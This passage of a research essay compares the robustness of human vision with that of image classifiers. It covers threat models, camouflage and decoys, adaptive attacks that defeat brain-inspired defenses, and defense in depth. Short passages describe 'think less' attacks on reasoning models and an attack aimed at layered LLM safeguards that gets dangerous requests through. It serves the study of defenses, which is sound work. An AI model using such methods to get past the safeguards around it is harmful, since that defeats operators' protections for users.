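| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |

McDonald and colleagues conclude that models that are already robust gain more from reasoning, but their table supports this only weakly. The undefended model also gained 6.5 points on attacked pictures, though this was not significant at their threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.042). Two much larger undefended models, choosing among 1,000 labels, gained 0.5 and 5 points.

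Reasoning made all three models better at labeling pictures, but only adversarial training reduced the harm from the attack. The attack lowered the undefended model's accuracy by 31.5 points when the model answered at once and by 37.5 points when it reasoned first. It lowered the lightly trained model's accuracy by 5.5 points either way, and it did not lower the heavily trained model's accuracy.

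A further experiment by McDonald and colleagues suggests why. They had each model describe the attacked pictures in words, then gave the descriptions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from Anthropic, to classify. The undefended model described a water bird as an abstract image of a person swimming. When Claude worked from this model's descriptions, longer reasoning didn't improve its accuracy, because the attack had already removed the information it needed. Claude couldn't consult the picture, whereas top-down processing in the brain, as Zhaoping describes it, can go back to the early visual areas for more detail.

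White-box attacks on the same three models showed a clearer difference. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 64/255 and tried to make the model misreport an object's shape, color or texture. As a crude way of adding computation, the researchers repeated a sentence in the prompt that described the object correctly. Five repetitions raised the average number of steps needed to fool the heavily trained model from 25 to 63, but raised it only from 6 to 7 for the undefended model. More steps make an attack slower, not impossible. With pixel changes this large, the attack on the robust model also made a round ball look cubic, so the model's answer was no longer clearly wrong.

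When robustness depends on extra computation, attackers can target that computation. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models also resist text attacks better when they reason for longer, but that longer reasoning makes them less robust if attackers can access the intermediate steps. Zaremba and colleagues devised a "think less" attack, which tries to make a model cut its reasoning short. It worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Defenders can at least watch for unusually short reasoning, which is easy to detect.

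## Which attackers human vision has had to withstand

In all the attacks on people described so far, a computer designed the altered pictures. Until a few years ago, the only attackers of human vision were animals and people without computers, who had to use things like paint, foliage and sleight of hand. If human vision adapted to those attackers, its success against them may be a poor guide to how well a classifier can resist an attacker with a computer.

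### Goal, knowledge and means

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most research on defenses had never stated a realistic threat model.

An attacker may want to cause any wrong answer or a particular one. Attackers may know all of the target's parameters, or may only be able to query it, perhaps a limited number of times. They also differ in which inputs they can produce. Under the strictest limit, they can only make changes that nobody could detect. A looser limit allows any change that preserves the content, as when a pirate crops a stream of a boxing match to get it past a copyright filter. Sometimes there is no limit, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face.

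Small perturbation budgets come closest to the strictest limit. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to stay within that limit and found no compelling case. For example, someone who wants driverless cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Either method works from any angle and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

The table sets out a threat model for human vision under natural conditions and one for a classifier in public use.

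| | Human vision under natural conditions | A deployed image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Usually to escape notice or to pass for something else | Any wrong label, or a chosen one |
| Inspection of parameters | Impossible | Possible if the file is public or stolen |
| Means | Real objects and actions, seen from changing angles in changing light | Often any image file, with control over every pixel |
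| Number of tries | Few for one attacker, many over generations | Often thousands or more, unless the operator limits them |
| Identical copies of the target | None | As many as the operator runs, perhaps also one on the attacker's computer |
| Cost of a failed attempt | Hunger, exposure, injury or death | Often almost nothing |

### What tries, copies and failures are worth

An attacker with enough tries doesn't need the parameters. *CamoEvo* (Hancock and Troscianko, 2022) evolved camouflage against human searchers this way. Volunteers looked for patterned triangles on photographs of scrub, leaf litter and spring vegetation, and had up to 15 seconds to click on each one. After every round of 24 triangles, a program discarded the patterns people found fastest and bred new ones from the rest, with random mutations. The program's only information about human vision was how long each search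 took. Over 15 rounds, people took significantly longer to find the triangles on all three backgrounds, although progress was slower on vegetation. A run takes 360 searches, or at most about half an hour.

This works because such patterns have few adjustable features. An experimenter who tried to estimate a gradient for a 224 × 224 color image by changing one pixel value at a time would need about 150,000 answers from the same person. At two seconds each, that would take 84 hours, and nearly all the answers would be useless, because changing a single value almost never changes what a person says. A classifier that processes 1,000 images a second can give that many answers in two and a half minutes, often with a numerical score for each label.

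Attackers may need far fewer tries than that. Gilmer and colleagues tested a digit classifier that nobody had yet broken within its L-infinity budget. They ignored the budget and drew a line at a random angle across each picture, which left the digit easy to read. The median number of tries before the classifier made a mistake was 6.

The consequences of failure limit how many times an attacker can try. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, independently of the others. Those odds are almost useless to a moth that a bird will eat after the first failure, but someone who can submit 10,000 pictures has a 99.995% chance of succeeding at least once. Operators can make the penalty for failure more severe. A social media site, for example, might ban users the first time they try to upload a forbidden picture.

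The best figures on identical copies come from birds. African cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of drongos, which reject eggs that look foreign. The cuckoos' forgeries are almost perfect on average, but drongo eggs vary from bird to bird, so a cuckoo's egg rarely lands in a nest that it matches well. *When perfection isn't enough* uses simulations based on real eggs to predict that drongos reject 93.7% of the forgeries, but would reject only 35.9% if all drongo eggs looked alike. The share that gets through would rise tenfold, even though the birds could see just as well.

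Every copy of a classifier has the same weaknesses, so a picture that fools one copy fools them all. People share weaknesses to a lesser degree. No two brains are identical, but people mostly agree about what they see, and perturbations that researchers computed without fitting a model to any participant have shifted the answers of large groups.

### Attacks that often succeed

Natural attackers often fool people, even when they know what they are looking for. In *Colour Polymorphism Protects Prey Individuals and Populations Against Predation*, 70 people searched for grasshoppers shown on a computer screen against pictures of the insects' natural background, and missed 30% of the 3,360 grasshoppers. Camouflage also works against birds. In *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value*, Walton and Stevens (2018) compared artificial peppered moths in unpolluted woodland.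 The pale moths, which match the lichen there, had a 21% higher survival rate than the dark ones.

Stage magicians can make people see things that aren't there. In *The Phantom Vanish Magic Trick*, Tompkins, Woods and Aimola Davies (2016) showed 420 people online five silent videos of a magician. In the first four, the magician handled a real object, such as a silver coin or a red ball. In the fifth, the magician only pretended to take an object out of a cup and make it disappear. When viewers described what they had seen, 32% reported an object. They wrote their descriptions after the video ended, so some may have inferred the object afterward without seeing it. Tompkins and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a magician only pretended to throw a ball into the air, and 63% of viewers reported seeing it.

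Magicians also hide things in plain view. *Magic and cognition* (De Lucas and Duñabeitia, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of magic and found that misdirection depends on more than where people look. In one experiment, most viewers didn't notice a lighter falling, and viewers could miss it even when they were looking at or near the right spot.

Armies use deception on a larger scale. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) describes inflatable tanks, aircraft and air defense systems. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* reports that Russian forces also place dummy weapons in full view near real ones that are much better hidden. Martelli's *Aerei e carri armati gonfiabili comprati dalla Cina* (2026) cites the *Telegraph* as reporting that an inflatable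 aircraft costs a few hundred dollars and that Ukraine spends thousands to hit a false target. If a decoy costs $300 and a strike costs $3,000, for example, the decoys pay for themselves if one in ten draws fire.

These attacks work on an observer who has time, memory and the chance to look again. The magic trick depends on memory, because the first four videos teach viewers to expect an object. None of the attackers needs a small change to an image, and the true class is clear, since an inflatable tank is not a real tank.

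These failures weaken the everyday impression that people are hard to fool, but they don't refute property R, which concerns small changes to a picture of something in plain view. They also show that a machine exactly as robust as a human would still be open to many practical attacks. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of an intruder who has to get past both a face recognition system and a guard. The intruder would do better with a high-quality mask that fools both than with patterned glasses that fool only the machine.

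### Robust to what the surroundings punished

These differences between the two threat models lead to an objection to the existence proof. People are robust to the changes that they or their ancestors suffered for misreading, so human vision is evidence only of robustness under the natural threat model. It can't show that a classifier could withstand attackers who have more information, more tries and control over every pixel.

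Biologists have some evidence that attackers shape vision. According to the Snake Detection Theory, described in *The Hidden Snake in the Grass*, the need to spot snakes drove much of the evolution of primate vision. African monkeys and apes have lived with snakes for about 100 million years and have the most advanced vision among primates, while the lemurs of Madagascar have had little exposure to snakes and see poorly.

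Kawai and He (2016), in *Breaking Snake Camouflage*, tested whether people are especially good at seeing snakes. Twenty students watched pictures of snakes, birds, cats and fish emerge from random noise in 20 steps. They identified more than 90% of the snakes when the pictures were still 60% noise, but couldn't recognize the other animals until the noise was down to 50% or less. However, each category had only four pictures, and the students did unexpectedly badly on birds, so part of the difference may come from the choice of pictures. The theory that primates evolved good eyesight to detect snakes also has critics. According to *Titi monkey neophobia and visual abilities allow for fast responses*, the main rival explanation is that primates needed it to find food.

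Reed warblers are a more direct example of a defense that changes with the threat. *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* reports experiments in which researchers put model cuckoo eggs in warblers' nests in 1985–86, 1997 and 2012. Cuckoos became rarer over this period, and the warblers' defenses declined too. But a bird that rejects fewer eggs doesn't necessarily see any worse, because it has less reason to risk throwing out one of its own when cuckoos are rare.

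An arms race doesn't necessarily make the defending visual system robust, either. *Coevolution of Camouflage* (Reynolds, 2023) simulates prey whose patterns evolve while their predators evolve and learn to find them. This can produce effective camouflage and skilled predators at the same time, which is consistent with people's mixed record against camouflage.

Defenders of the existence proof can fairly reply that people also resist changes that none of their ancestors ever met. For example, people hardly notice a perturbation of 4/255 that makes networks fail, though no one's survival has ever depended on resisting one. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* reports that people also coped with artificial noise on which early networks failed. Human robustness is therefore probably general, and it may be a side effect of recognizing objects by shape,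 which small changes hardly affect.

But attackers designed these small perturbations to fool networks, and the artificial noise wasn't meant to fool anyone. When researchers attacked human vision using robust networks as surrogates, people did give the wrong answers.

This weakens the reply but doesn't refute it, because those attacks used far larger changes than the crocodile conjecture allows. Human vision may well be robust in general to much smaller changes, but no one with a good enough model of the brain has tried to fool it with them.

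### Illusions as evidence of blind spots

Borji argues that visual illusions don't excuse the weakness of networks, as some people suggest, partly because illusions take more skill to make. In Borji's view, vision also evolved to avoid deadly mistakes, and it gave up a very small amount of accuracy in exchange for great robustness. We can't tell the temperature of water in degrees by dipping a finger in it, or the exact brightness of a point by looking at it, because touch and sight mainly register differences. Illusions are a minor drawback of this tradeoff, whereas adversarial examples are common and can cause serious errors.

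Much of the objection about threat models still holds under this defense of human vision. If vision is reliable because mistakes used to be deadly, it may not be reliable where mistakes have only recently begun to matter. Borji also points out that different illusions exploit different brain functions, such as motion processing and the grouping of shapes, and suggests that more complicated models may have more adversarial examples. By the same reasoning, the brain should be vulnerable to more attacks than a simple classifier is.

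*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, takes the comparison between illusions and adversarial examples more seriously. Illusions reveal the assumptions that the human visual system makes about the world. Adversarial examples may work similarly, by moving an image away from the natural images that a network was trained to handle. The review acknowledges that people design illusions by hand, while algorithms generate adversarial examples.

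Designing a visual illusion takes skill, but neural networks may eventually be able to do it. *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions* (2018) trained small networks to remove noise or blur from photographs or to correct their colors, then tested them on five common illusions. Even a network with a single hidden layer of eight filters responded to several of them as people do, so the illusions seem to be a by-product of useful processing. The researchers planned to use networks to generate new illusions. But a follow-up, *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), found that the networks' illusions may differ considerably from human ones, so illusions designed on a network may not work on people.

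Illusions are weak evidence for or against the robustness of human vision. They show that people make systematic errors even when they look carefully. But most of these errors concern properties such as brightness, color or motion, and someone who misjudges the shade of a gray square still recognizes it as a square.

### If surrogates of the brain keep improving

The natural threat model is already out of date. People now spend hours a day looking at screens, where someone else can control every pixel. A large website can show slightly different versions of a picture to millions of visitors and record which ones they click on. A crowd could give 150,000 answers, far more than one person could give in one sitting, and because people see alike, what an attacker learns from some people would help to fool others. The attacker still can't inspect anyone's brain, but a good enough surrogate model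 of human vision would work almost as well.

Very small perturbations would make more sense as a threat to people than to machine classifiers. An attacker who targets a stop sign classifier rarely needs to hide the change, because often nobody is watching. But people may stop trusting a picture if they notice that someone has altered it, so an attacker who targets them has more reason to keep the change small.

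Gilmer and colleagues add that it matters who moves first, because a defender who has seen the attacker's method can train against it, while one who commits first must be ready for every possible method. A deployed classifier has to commit first, but its owner can retrain it after an attack. Nobody can retrain the human visual system in the same way, and evolution would take many generations to change it. Individuals can learn to resist some tricks. De Lucas and Duñabeitia found that people who know how a trick works are better at catching misdirection. Other tricks rely on the way vision automatically fills in hidden parts of an object, and these can still work on people who know the secret.

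Suppose someone eventually finds changes of 0.01 per pixel value that make people see a crocodile in almost any photograph. Human vision would not have changed, but it would no longer be evidence that perception can be robust to changes of that size. It would never have been such evidence, because the harmful changes existed before anyone found them.

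## Whether knowing it is possible helps anyone build it

An engineer who accepts that human vision withstands small changes still has to decide what to build. Similarly, a chess player who knows that a position contains a forced mate will keep looking for it, but still has to find the first move. Human vision may help engineers only by giving them a reason to keep looking, though it would help far more if they could copy it.

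Fort, who thinks no small change to an image could make a person mistake a cat for a rocket, urges engineers to borrow from the brain. Some have copied the structure of the eye, and others have trained networks to respond as neurons do. Either approach is useful only if it withstands an attacker who knows about it. Many defenses appear to work because they hide the gradient, which attackers use to find pixel changes that raise the loss. Researchers call this gradient masking. The harmful changes still exist, and although a standard attack misses them, an adaptive attack designed for that defense often finds them.

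### Copying the eye

The retina samples a scene finely at the center of gaze and more coarsely toward the edges. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020) resampled each picture this way around five fixed points and averaged the network's scores over the five views. Their second design imitated the primary visual cortex, where neurons at each location respond to details of several sizes. It cut out squares of increasing size around each point and shrank the larger ones to the size of the smallest.

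The attacks accounted for the defense by passing gradients through the resampling. Both designs still raised accuracy under attack, by about 0 to 30% at budgets of up to 0.02, or 5/255. The retinal design did not lower accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures, where it scored 62.9%, compared with 61.3% for an ordinary network that looked at five places. But the gain under attack disappeared at larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to about zero at 0.05, and an adversarially trained network did better than either design. Most of the attacks used only 5 steps. Raising that to 20 hardly changed the gain, but attacks now often use hundreds.

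A more recent attempt copies gap junctions, the electrical links through which neighboring cells in the retina share current. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, put a simulated sheet of light-sensitive cells, one for each pixel, in front of three ordinary networks. The voltage $V_i$ of cell $i$ changes according to

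$$c\,\frac{dV_i}{dt}=-g_L(V_i-E_L)+g\sum_j(V_j-V_i)+I_i$$

where $I_i$ is the current that the pixel's brightness produces, the term with $g_L$ is leakage, and the sum runs over neighboring cells. The sum pulls each cell toward its neighbors, which smooths out fine differences between pixels.

Yue and colleagues attacked gray versions of the CIFAR-10 pictures with a perturbation budget of 0.03, just under 8/255. The three filtered networks kept 44 to 68% accuracy, and 69 to 85% after training on pictures with random black and white specks. At face value, the best result, 85%, is higher than the 74% that Bartoldson and colleagues' network keeps on the color pictures.

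However, Yue and colleagues had computed each perturbation without accounting for the filter, and only then passed the picture through it. When they rewrote the filter as network layers and included those layers in the attack's gradient calculation, the protection disappeared. They suggest that the eye benefits from a similar barrier, since the cortex sends no signals back to the retina. But an attacker calculates the gradient on a computer, which doesn't require any signals to travel from the cortex to the retina. If such a barrier protects the eye, it does so only because nobody has a model of the eye and brain accurate enough for that calculation.

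### Training on brain recordings

Engineers can also copy what neurons do without knowing how they do it. A network learns to label pictures as usual, but training also rewards it when its internal layers respond to pictures as a brain did. Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026), in *Monkey upload*, write the combined loss as

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{labels}}+\sum_{b}\lambda_b\,L_{\text{align},b}$$

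where $b$ runs over brain areas and $\lambda_b$ sets how much each area counts. They used recordings from macaques at three stages of the visual pathway: 166 neurons in the primary visual cortex, 88 sites in an intermediate area called V4, and 168 sites in IT.

The benefits were small. Jain and colleagues compared three ways of measuring alignment on 19 ordinary distortions, such as fog and blur. The best method significantly improved accuracy on four distortions, and another did so on none. With one method, pairing the recordings with the wrong pictures made no difference, so the network can't have learned much from what the monkeys saw. Earlier researchers had similarly found that random data with the same statistics as recordings from the primary visual cortex helped about as much as the recordings themselves. Jain and colleagues did not test attacks, but they note that Dapello and co-workers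 reported better resistance to them in 2022, after training a deeper network on IT recordings alone.

Recordings from people have given clearer results against attackers. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, studied networks that were each guided by brain scans from one of seven regions along the visual pathway, taken while people looked at photographs. The guided networks resisted white-box attacks better than an unguided one, and later regions helped more than earlier ones. Random signals, or scans matched with the wrong pictures, gave no such benefit. The guidance changes only the network's parameters and adds no filter or noise that could mask the gradient, so the attacker knew the whole defense. The attacks were standard projected gradient descent, though, and Shao and colleagues summarize the results as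 the area under a curve of accuracy against attack budget, which is hard to compare with benchmark scores.

They also tried to find out what the networks had learned from the brain. One candidate was spatial frequency, which measures how rapidly brightness varies across a picture. Low frequencies carry coarse shapes, and high frequencies carry fine texture. People rely heavily on a narrow middle band, from 28 to 56 cycles across the picture. The more robust networks tended to rely more on this band, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation for the lowest frequencies was 0.87.

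Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to rely on these bands by scrambling the other frequencies in some of the training pictures. The more strongly they trained a network to rely on the human band, the less robust it became. Networks trained to rely on low frequencies became slightly more robust, but those trained to rely on both were less robust than ordinary networks. The human band therefore correlated almost perfectly with robustness but didn't cause it. Shao and colleagues suspect that robustness depends on how the brain arranges categories relative to one another, but they haven't isolated which part of that arrangement helps.

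An engineer who copies one visible feature of human vision may thus copy a side effect. Training a network on the recordings avoids having to choose a feature and makes the network somewhat more robust, but the engineer doesn't learn why.

### A defense with human-looking errors

Fort's own proposal, "Ensemble everything everywhere", developed with Balaji Lakshminarayanan, attracted more attention than any of these. It gives a network several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and makes a separate prediction from each of several internal layers. A rule called CrossMax then combines the predictions. For each label, it adjusts the layers' scores and takes the third highest, so that one or two layers fooled by an attacker can't determine the answer.

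Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks at 8/255, and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. They used no adversarial training, which Fort said reduced computation by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The perturbations also looked meaningful. When an attacker altered a blank image to make the network classify it as "cat", the result looked like a cat. This also happens with adversarially trained networks, so it seemed to be a sign of real robustness.

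In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defense with its published code and attacked it with methods increasingly adapted to it. Each of the last three rows adds to the attack in the row above it.

| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
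| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbation computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

None of the techniques was new. The decisive one was to replace CrossMax with a plain average, compute the perturbation on that easier-to-attack copy, and use it against the real defense. CrossMax and the random noise had both been masking the gradient.

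An earlier version of this evaluation contained a bug that allowed perturbations up to ten times the agreed size. Fort found the bug, and the table shows the corrected results. Zhang and colleagues tested networks without adversarial training on 100 pictures. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported higher figures for larger, adversarially trained networks that they had not released.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that arguments from the human visual system can help in designing a defense but are "by no means a trustworthy signal of robustness". Here the resemblance to human vision did some harm by making a weak evaluation more convincing. The perturbations that fool attack-resistant networks tend to look meaningful to people, but so can those that fool a network with little resistance.

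They add that adaptive attacks have eventually broken every defense of this general kind except those based on adversarial training. Two other approaches have mathematical guarantees. One is to prove that no change to a picture within a set size limit can alter the network's answer, and the other is to average the network's answers over many noisy copies of the picture, often 1,000. None of these three approaches imitates the anatomy of the eye or brain.

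### What scaling could achieve

Adversarial training has improved steadily, and Bartoldson and colleagues tried to forecast how far it can go. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial pictures in the style of CIFAR-10, and fitted the loss under attack with the formula

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training pictures. $E$ is the loss that would remain if both grew without limit, and $B$ and $E$ both shrink as the artificial pictures become more realistic.

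The formula showed that earlier researchers had divided their computation badly between network size and data. With a better division, Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record using 20% less computation to train the network and 70% less to run it. They then used more computation to raise the record from 71% to 74%.

The group forecasts that accuracy under attack will eventually level off near 90%, which is roughly its estimate of human accuracy on attacked pictures. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which the group equates to 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips of the time. Its best network took a little over $10^{21}$, roughly a billionth as many.

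The exponent is only a rough estimate, because small errors in a fitted curve become very large when it is extrapolated over nine orders of magnitude. Suppose the remaining gap to the plateau shrinks as a power of computation. Cutting it from 16 percentage points to 1 over those nine orders requires a power of about 0.134. If the power were 0.2, $10^{27}$ operations would be enough, a thousand times fewer. The forecast also assumes the same type of network and training recipe. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that people need to find better ones, and human vision gives some reason to expect that they exist.

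Few people still seem to be competing for the record, judging by the lack of recent models on RobustBench. On ImageNet, the high score of Wang and co-workers' billion-parameter network also came from scale.

Making networks larger also makes them somewhat more robust, even without adversarial training. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. A tenfold increase in model size reduced the success rate of attacks by about 13.4% on average, and a tenfold increase in data reduced it by about 3.2%. But the attacks, such as random noise, geometric masks and changes of style, were not optimized against the models.

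### Robust models that see differently from people

If adversarial training did reach human accuracy under attack, the result might still not see as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this on the four strong robust models compared at the start, by searching for pictures on which two of the models confidently disagree. For a pair of models $f$ and $g$ and two categories $A$ and $B$, the search minimizes

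$$-\log f(A\mid x)-\log g(B\mid x)$$

which is small only if $f$ is confident that picture $x$ shows $A$ and $g$ is confident that it shows $B$. They didn't adjust pixels directly. They adjusted the 130 numbers that control an image generator trained on ImageNet, so the pictures contained objectlike forms and not static. The search needed only the models' outputs, not their gradients.

The experiment used 1,008 pictures, three for each combination of six pairs of models and 56 ordered pairs of categories, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people each judged 168 pictures with no time limit, choosing between the two categories and stating how sure they were. Each picture received ten judgments.

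| Predictor of one person's choice | Correct |
|---|---|
| Each of the four models, on pictures that set it against another | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four models, on pictures that set two others against each other | 64.6–72.0% |
| Each of 17 robust models that played no part in making the pictures | 60.7–73.2% |
| The majority of the other people who saw the picture | 85.0–86.8% |

The design partly explains why the first row looks so bad. The two models always give opposite answers, and a person has to choose one of those answers, so every choice agrees with exactly one model. The average over the four models therefore had to be 50%, whatever people saw.

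The design still allowed one of the four models to outperform the others, though. A model that saw as people do would have predicted their choices about as well as other people did, scoring 85.5 to 87.9% in a simulation by Reznik and colleagues. The actual models each stayed near 50%, even on pictures where all ten people agreed. When people said they were certain, the models correctly predicted their choices 48.0 to 52.6% of the time, while the majority choice of the other people matched theirs at least 92.6% of the time.

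The 17 other models are better evidence of a general gap, because the design did not fix their average and nobody had searched for pictures that would mislead them in particular. Their answers matched people's about as often as they matched one another's, roughly two-thirds of the time. The more robust models were no closer to people than the less robust ones.

Adversarial training permits this because it controls a network's answers only near the training pictures. Two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart in L2 distance, and a budget of 4/255 reaches at most 6.1 from each. Along the straight line between a photograph of a lion and one of a race car, at least 117 of the 130 units lie outside both budgets. A network can satisfy the robustness requirement and put the boundary between the two categories anywhere in that stretch. People also have a boundary there and largely agree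 on where it is, but adversarial training gives the network no information about it.

Robustness and human-like vision are therefore different goals, and the existence proof concerns only robustness. A machine could have property R and still disagree with people about every strange picture. That would be harmless for some uses, but it matters for a content filter, because an uploader doesn't have to start from a photograph or stay within a budget. The uploader can search, as Reznik and colleagues did, for a picture that people recognize as forbidden but the filter doesn't.

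Comparisons with monkeys' brains support the same conclusion. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026) used the internal activity of monkeys and models to measure how strongly each picture favored one category over another, such as "car" over "plane". They then correlated these measurements between observers. The correlation between two monkeys was 0.57. Standard models had an average correlation of 0.29 with the monkeys, and nine adversarially trained models averaged 0.27. Many of the adversarially trained models were very similar to each other, with a correlation of 0.69 among those trained by similar procedures. Adversarial training seems to lead networks toward a common solution that differs from the monkeys' solution.

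Adversarial training does better on another measure. In *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, Feng, Linsley and colleagues looked at which pixels the smallest successful perturbation changes. As standard networks became more accurate on ImageNet, they tolerated larger perturbations, but those perturbations fell less and less on the features people need for recognition. Adversarial training increased both the tolerance and the overlap with those features. So did "harmonization", which trains a network to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do, and it didn't lower accuracy on ImageNet. These results are compatible with the other two studies, since a network can rely on the same parts of a picture as people and still draw the boundaries between categories differently. They also suggest that data about people can make a network more robust even if nobody understands the brain well enough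 to copy it.

### Ordinary pictures without an attacker

Today's most capable models that accept images are general-purpose systems that answer questions in words. They can be compared with people on pictures that nobody has altered to fool a model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that people should find easy, some with pictures and some in text alone. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers chose starting questions partly because a failure by a leading model would be surprising, and grouped each with close variants.

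They tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Much of that drop comes from requiring several correct answers, since four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time are all right only 88.5% of the time. But the drop does show that the errors aren't confined to a few impossible questions that a user could learn to avoid.

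Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. That share depends partly on how many questions involve pictures, but longer reasoning also helped much less with visual questions than with text questions. The models' remaining weakness is therefore mostly in seeing, where human vision is supposed to be the example to follow.

The gap is wider when a task requires looking back and forth. In July, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 such tasks, including counting the separate regions in a drawing. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 9 right, or 10.6%, while three people averaged 96.1%. Stronger models have come out since. In November, *HumanSightBench* (2026), a collection of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, still showed consistent weaknesses in the models it tested.

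None of these tests measures resistance to attack. But the earlier definition of robustness counts any wrong answer within the budget as a failure, including a wrong answer to the unaltered picture, so a system that miscounts coffee mugs fails even without an attack.

### What engineers have taken from human vision

On CIFAR-10, the best defense's accuracy under attack rose from below 50% in 2018 to 74% in 2024. Fort quotes the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, one of Zhang's co-authors, as telling a workshop in 2024 that the field had written "over 9000 papers in ten years and got nowhere", which is too harsh given that progress. But the gains in accuracy came mainly from adversarial training with more data, larger networks and better use of computation. Defenses that imitate the eye contributed almost nothing, and training on brain recordings has not yet produced a defense that competes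 on the same benchmarks.

Since the first experiments, engineers have used the robustness of human vision to decide which changes to a picture a network should ignore. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep giving an altered picture its original label, which engineers assume is still right because people still see the same thing. Where that assumption fails, as with the handwritten 3 that became a 5, the network learns the wrong label. Human vision has helped engineers much less with how to build a network that ignores the changes it should.

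## Robust models or layered defenses

An engineer who can't yet build a robust classifier can still try to build a secure system that contains a weak one. Elsayed and colleagues thought that security research should perhaps move in that direction if adversarial examples turned out to fool people too. The usual method is defense in depth, which uses several successive safeguards so that the whole system need not fail when one of them does. A website that screens uploaded pictures might run an image classifier, compare each picture with a list of known forbidden ones, limit how much a new account can post, and send doubtful pictures to a human reviewer.

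Safety engineers often picture safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an accident happens only when the holes line up. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) contrast layering safeguards with searching for a single, extremely dependable technique to keep AI systems from causing harm. They think no single technique is reliable enough when a failure would be catastrophic.

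*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) warns that developers sometimes confuse making a model more robust with layering defenses. They harden a model and call the result defense in depth, although it is still only one layer, even if it is harder to breach. By that standard, adversarial training strengthens an existing safeguard rather than adding another.

### What an extra layer is worth

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". In the simplest case, the safeguards fail independently. If safeguard $i$ misses a share $m_i$ of attacks, the share that gets past all of them is the product $\prod_i m_i$. Three safeguards that each miss 10% let through 0.1%. Dung and Mai consider ten such safeguards, which would let through one attack in ten billion. But if all ten always fail on the same attacks, they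 let through 10%, the same as one safeguard alone.

Most real systems lie between these extremes. Let $c_2$ be the share of attacks that the second safeguard misses among those that passed the first, and $c_3$ the share that the third misses among those that passed both. The total is then

$$m_1\,c_2\,c_3$$

| Arrangement | Share of attacks that gets through |
|---|---|
| A model that misses 10%, with nothing behind it | 10% |
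| The same model and two more safeguards that each miss 10%, all failing independently | 0.1% |
| The same model and two safeguards that each miss half of what reaches them | 2.5% |
| A model improved to 2%, with nothing behind it | 2% |
| The improved model and two safeguards that each miss half of what reaches them | 0.5% |

With this much overlap, three safeguards do worse than one improved model. If two safeguards each miss 10% of all attacks, and the second misses half of what the first missed, the correlation between their failures is $(0.05-0.01)/(0.1\times0.9)$, or about 0.44. Such overlap is realistic. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven safeguards for one language model, in which the correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.75 across the fifteen pairs that researchers could measure.

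Almost all of that correlation vanished when the researchers compared only attacks of similar difficulty. The safeguards apparently failed together because some attacks were hard for all of them to catch. Suppose half of all attacks are hard, and three safeguards each miss 1% of easy attacks and 19% of hard ones, failing independently at each level of difficulty. Each safeguard then misses 10% of attacks overall. Multiplying those overall miss rates predicts that 0.1% of attacks will get past all three, but 0.34% do. An attacker who sends only hard attacks succeeds 0.69% of the time.

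Attackers can also study the layers. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built safeguards that stopped every standard attack on one set of dangerous requests, but an attack aimed at the safeguards succeeded on 71% of the set. If testers measure a layer's miss rate using only attacks that aren't aimed at it, their estimate may therefore be far too low.

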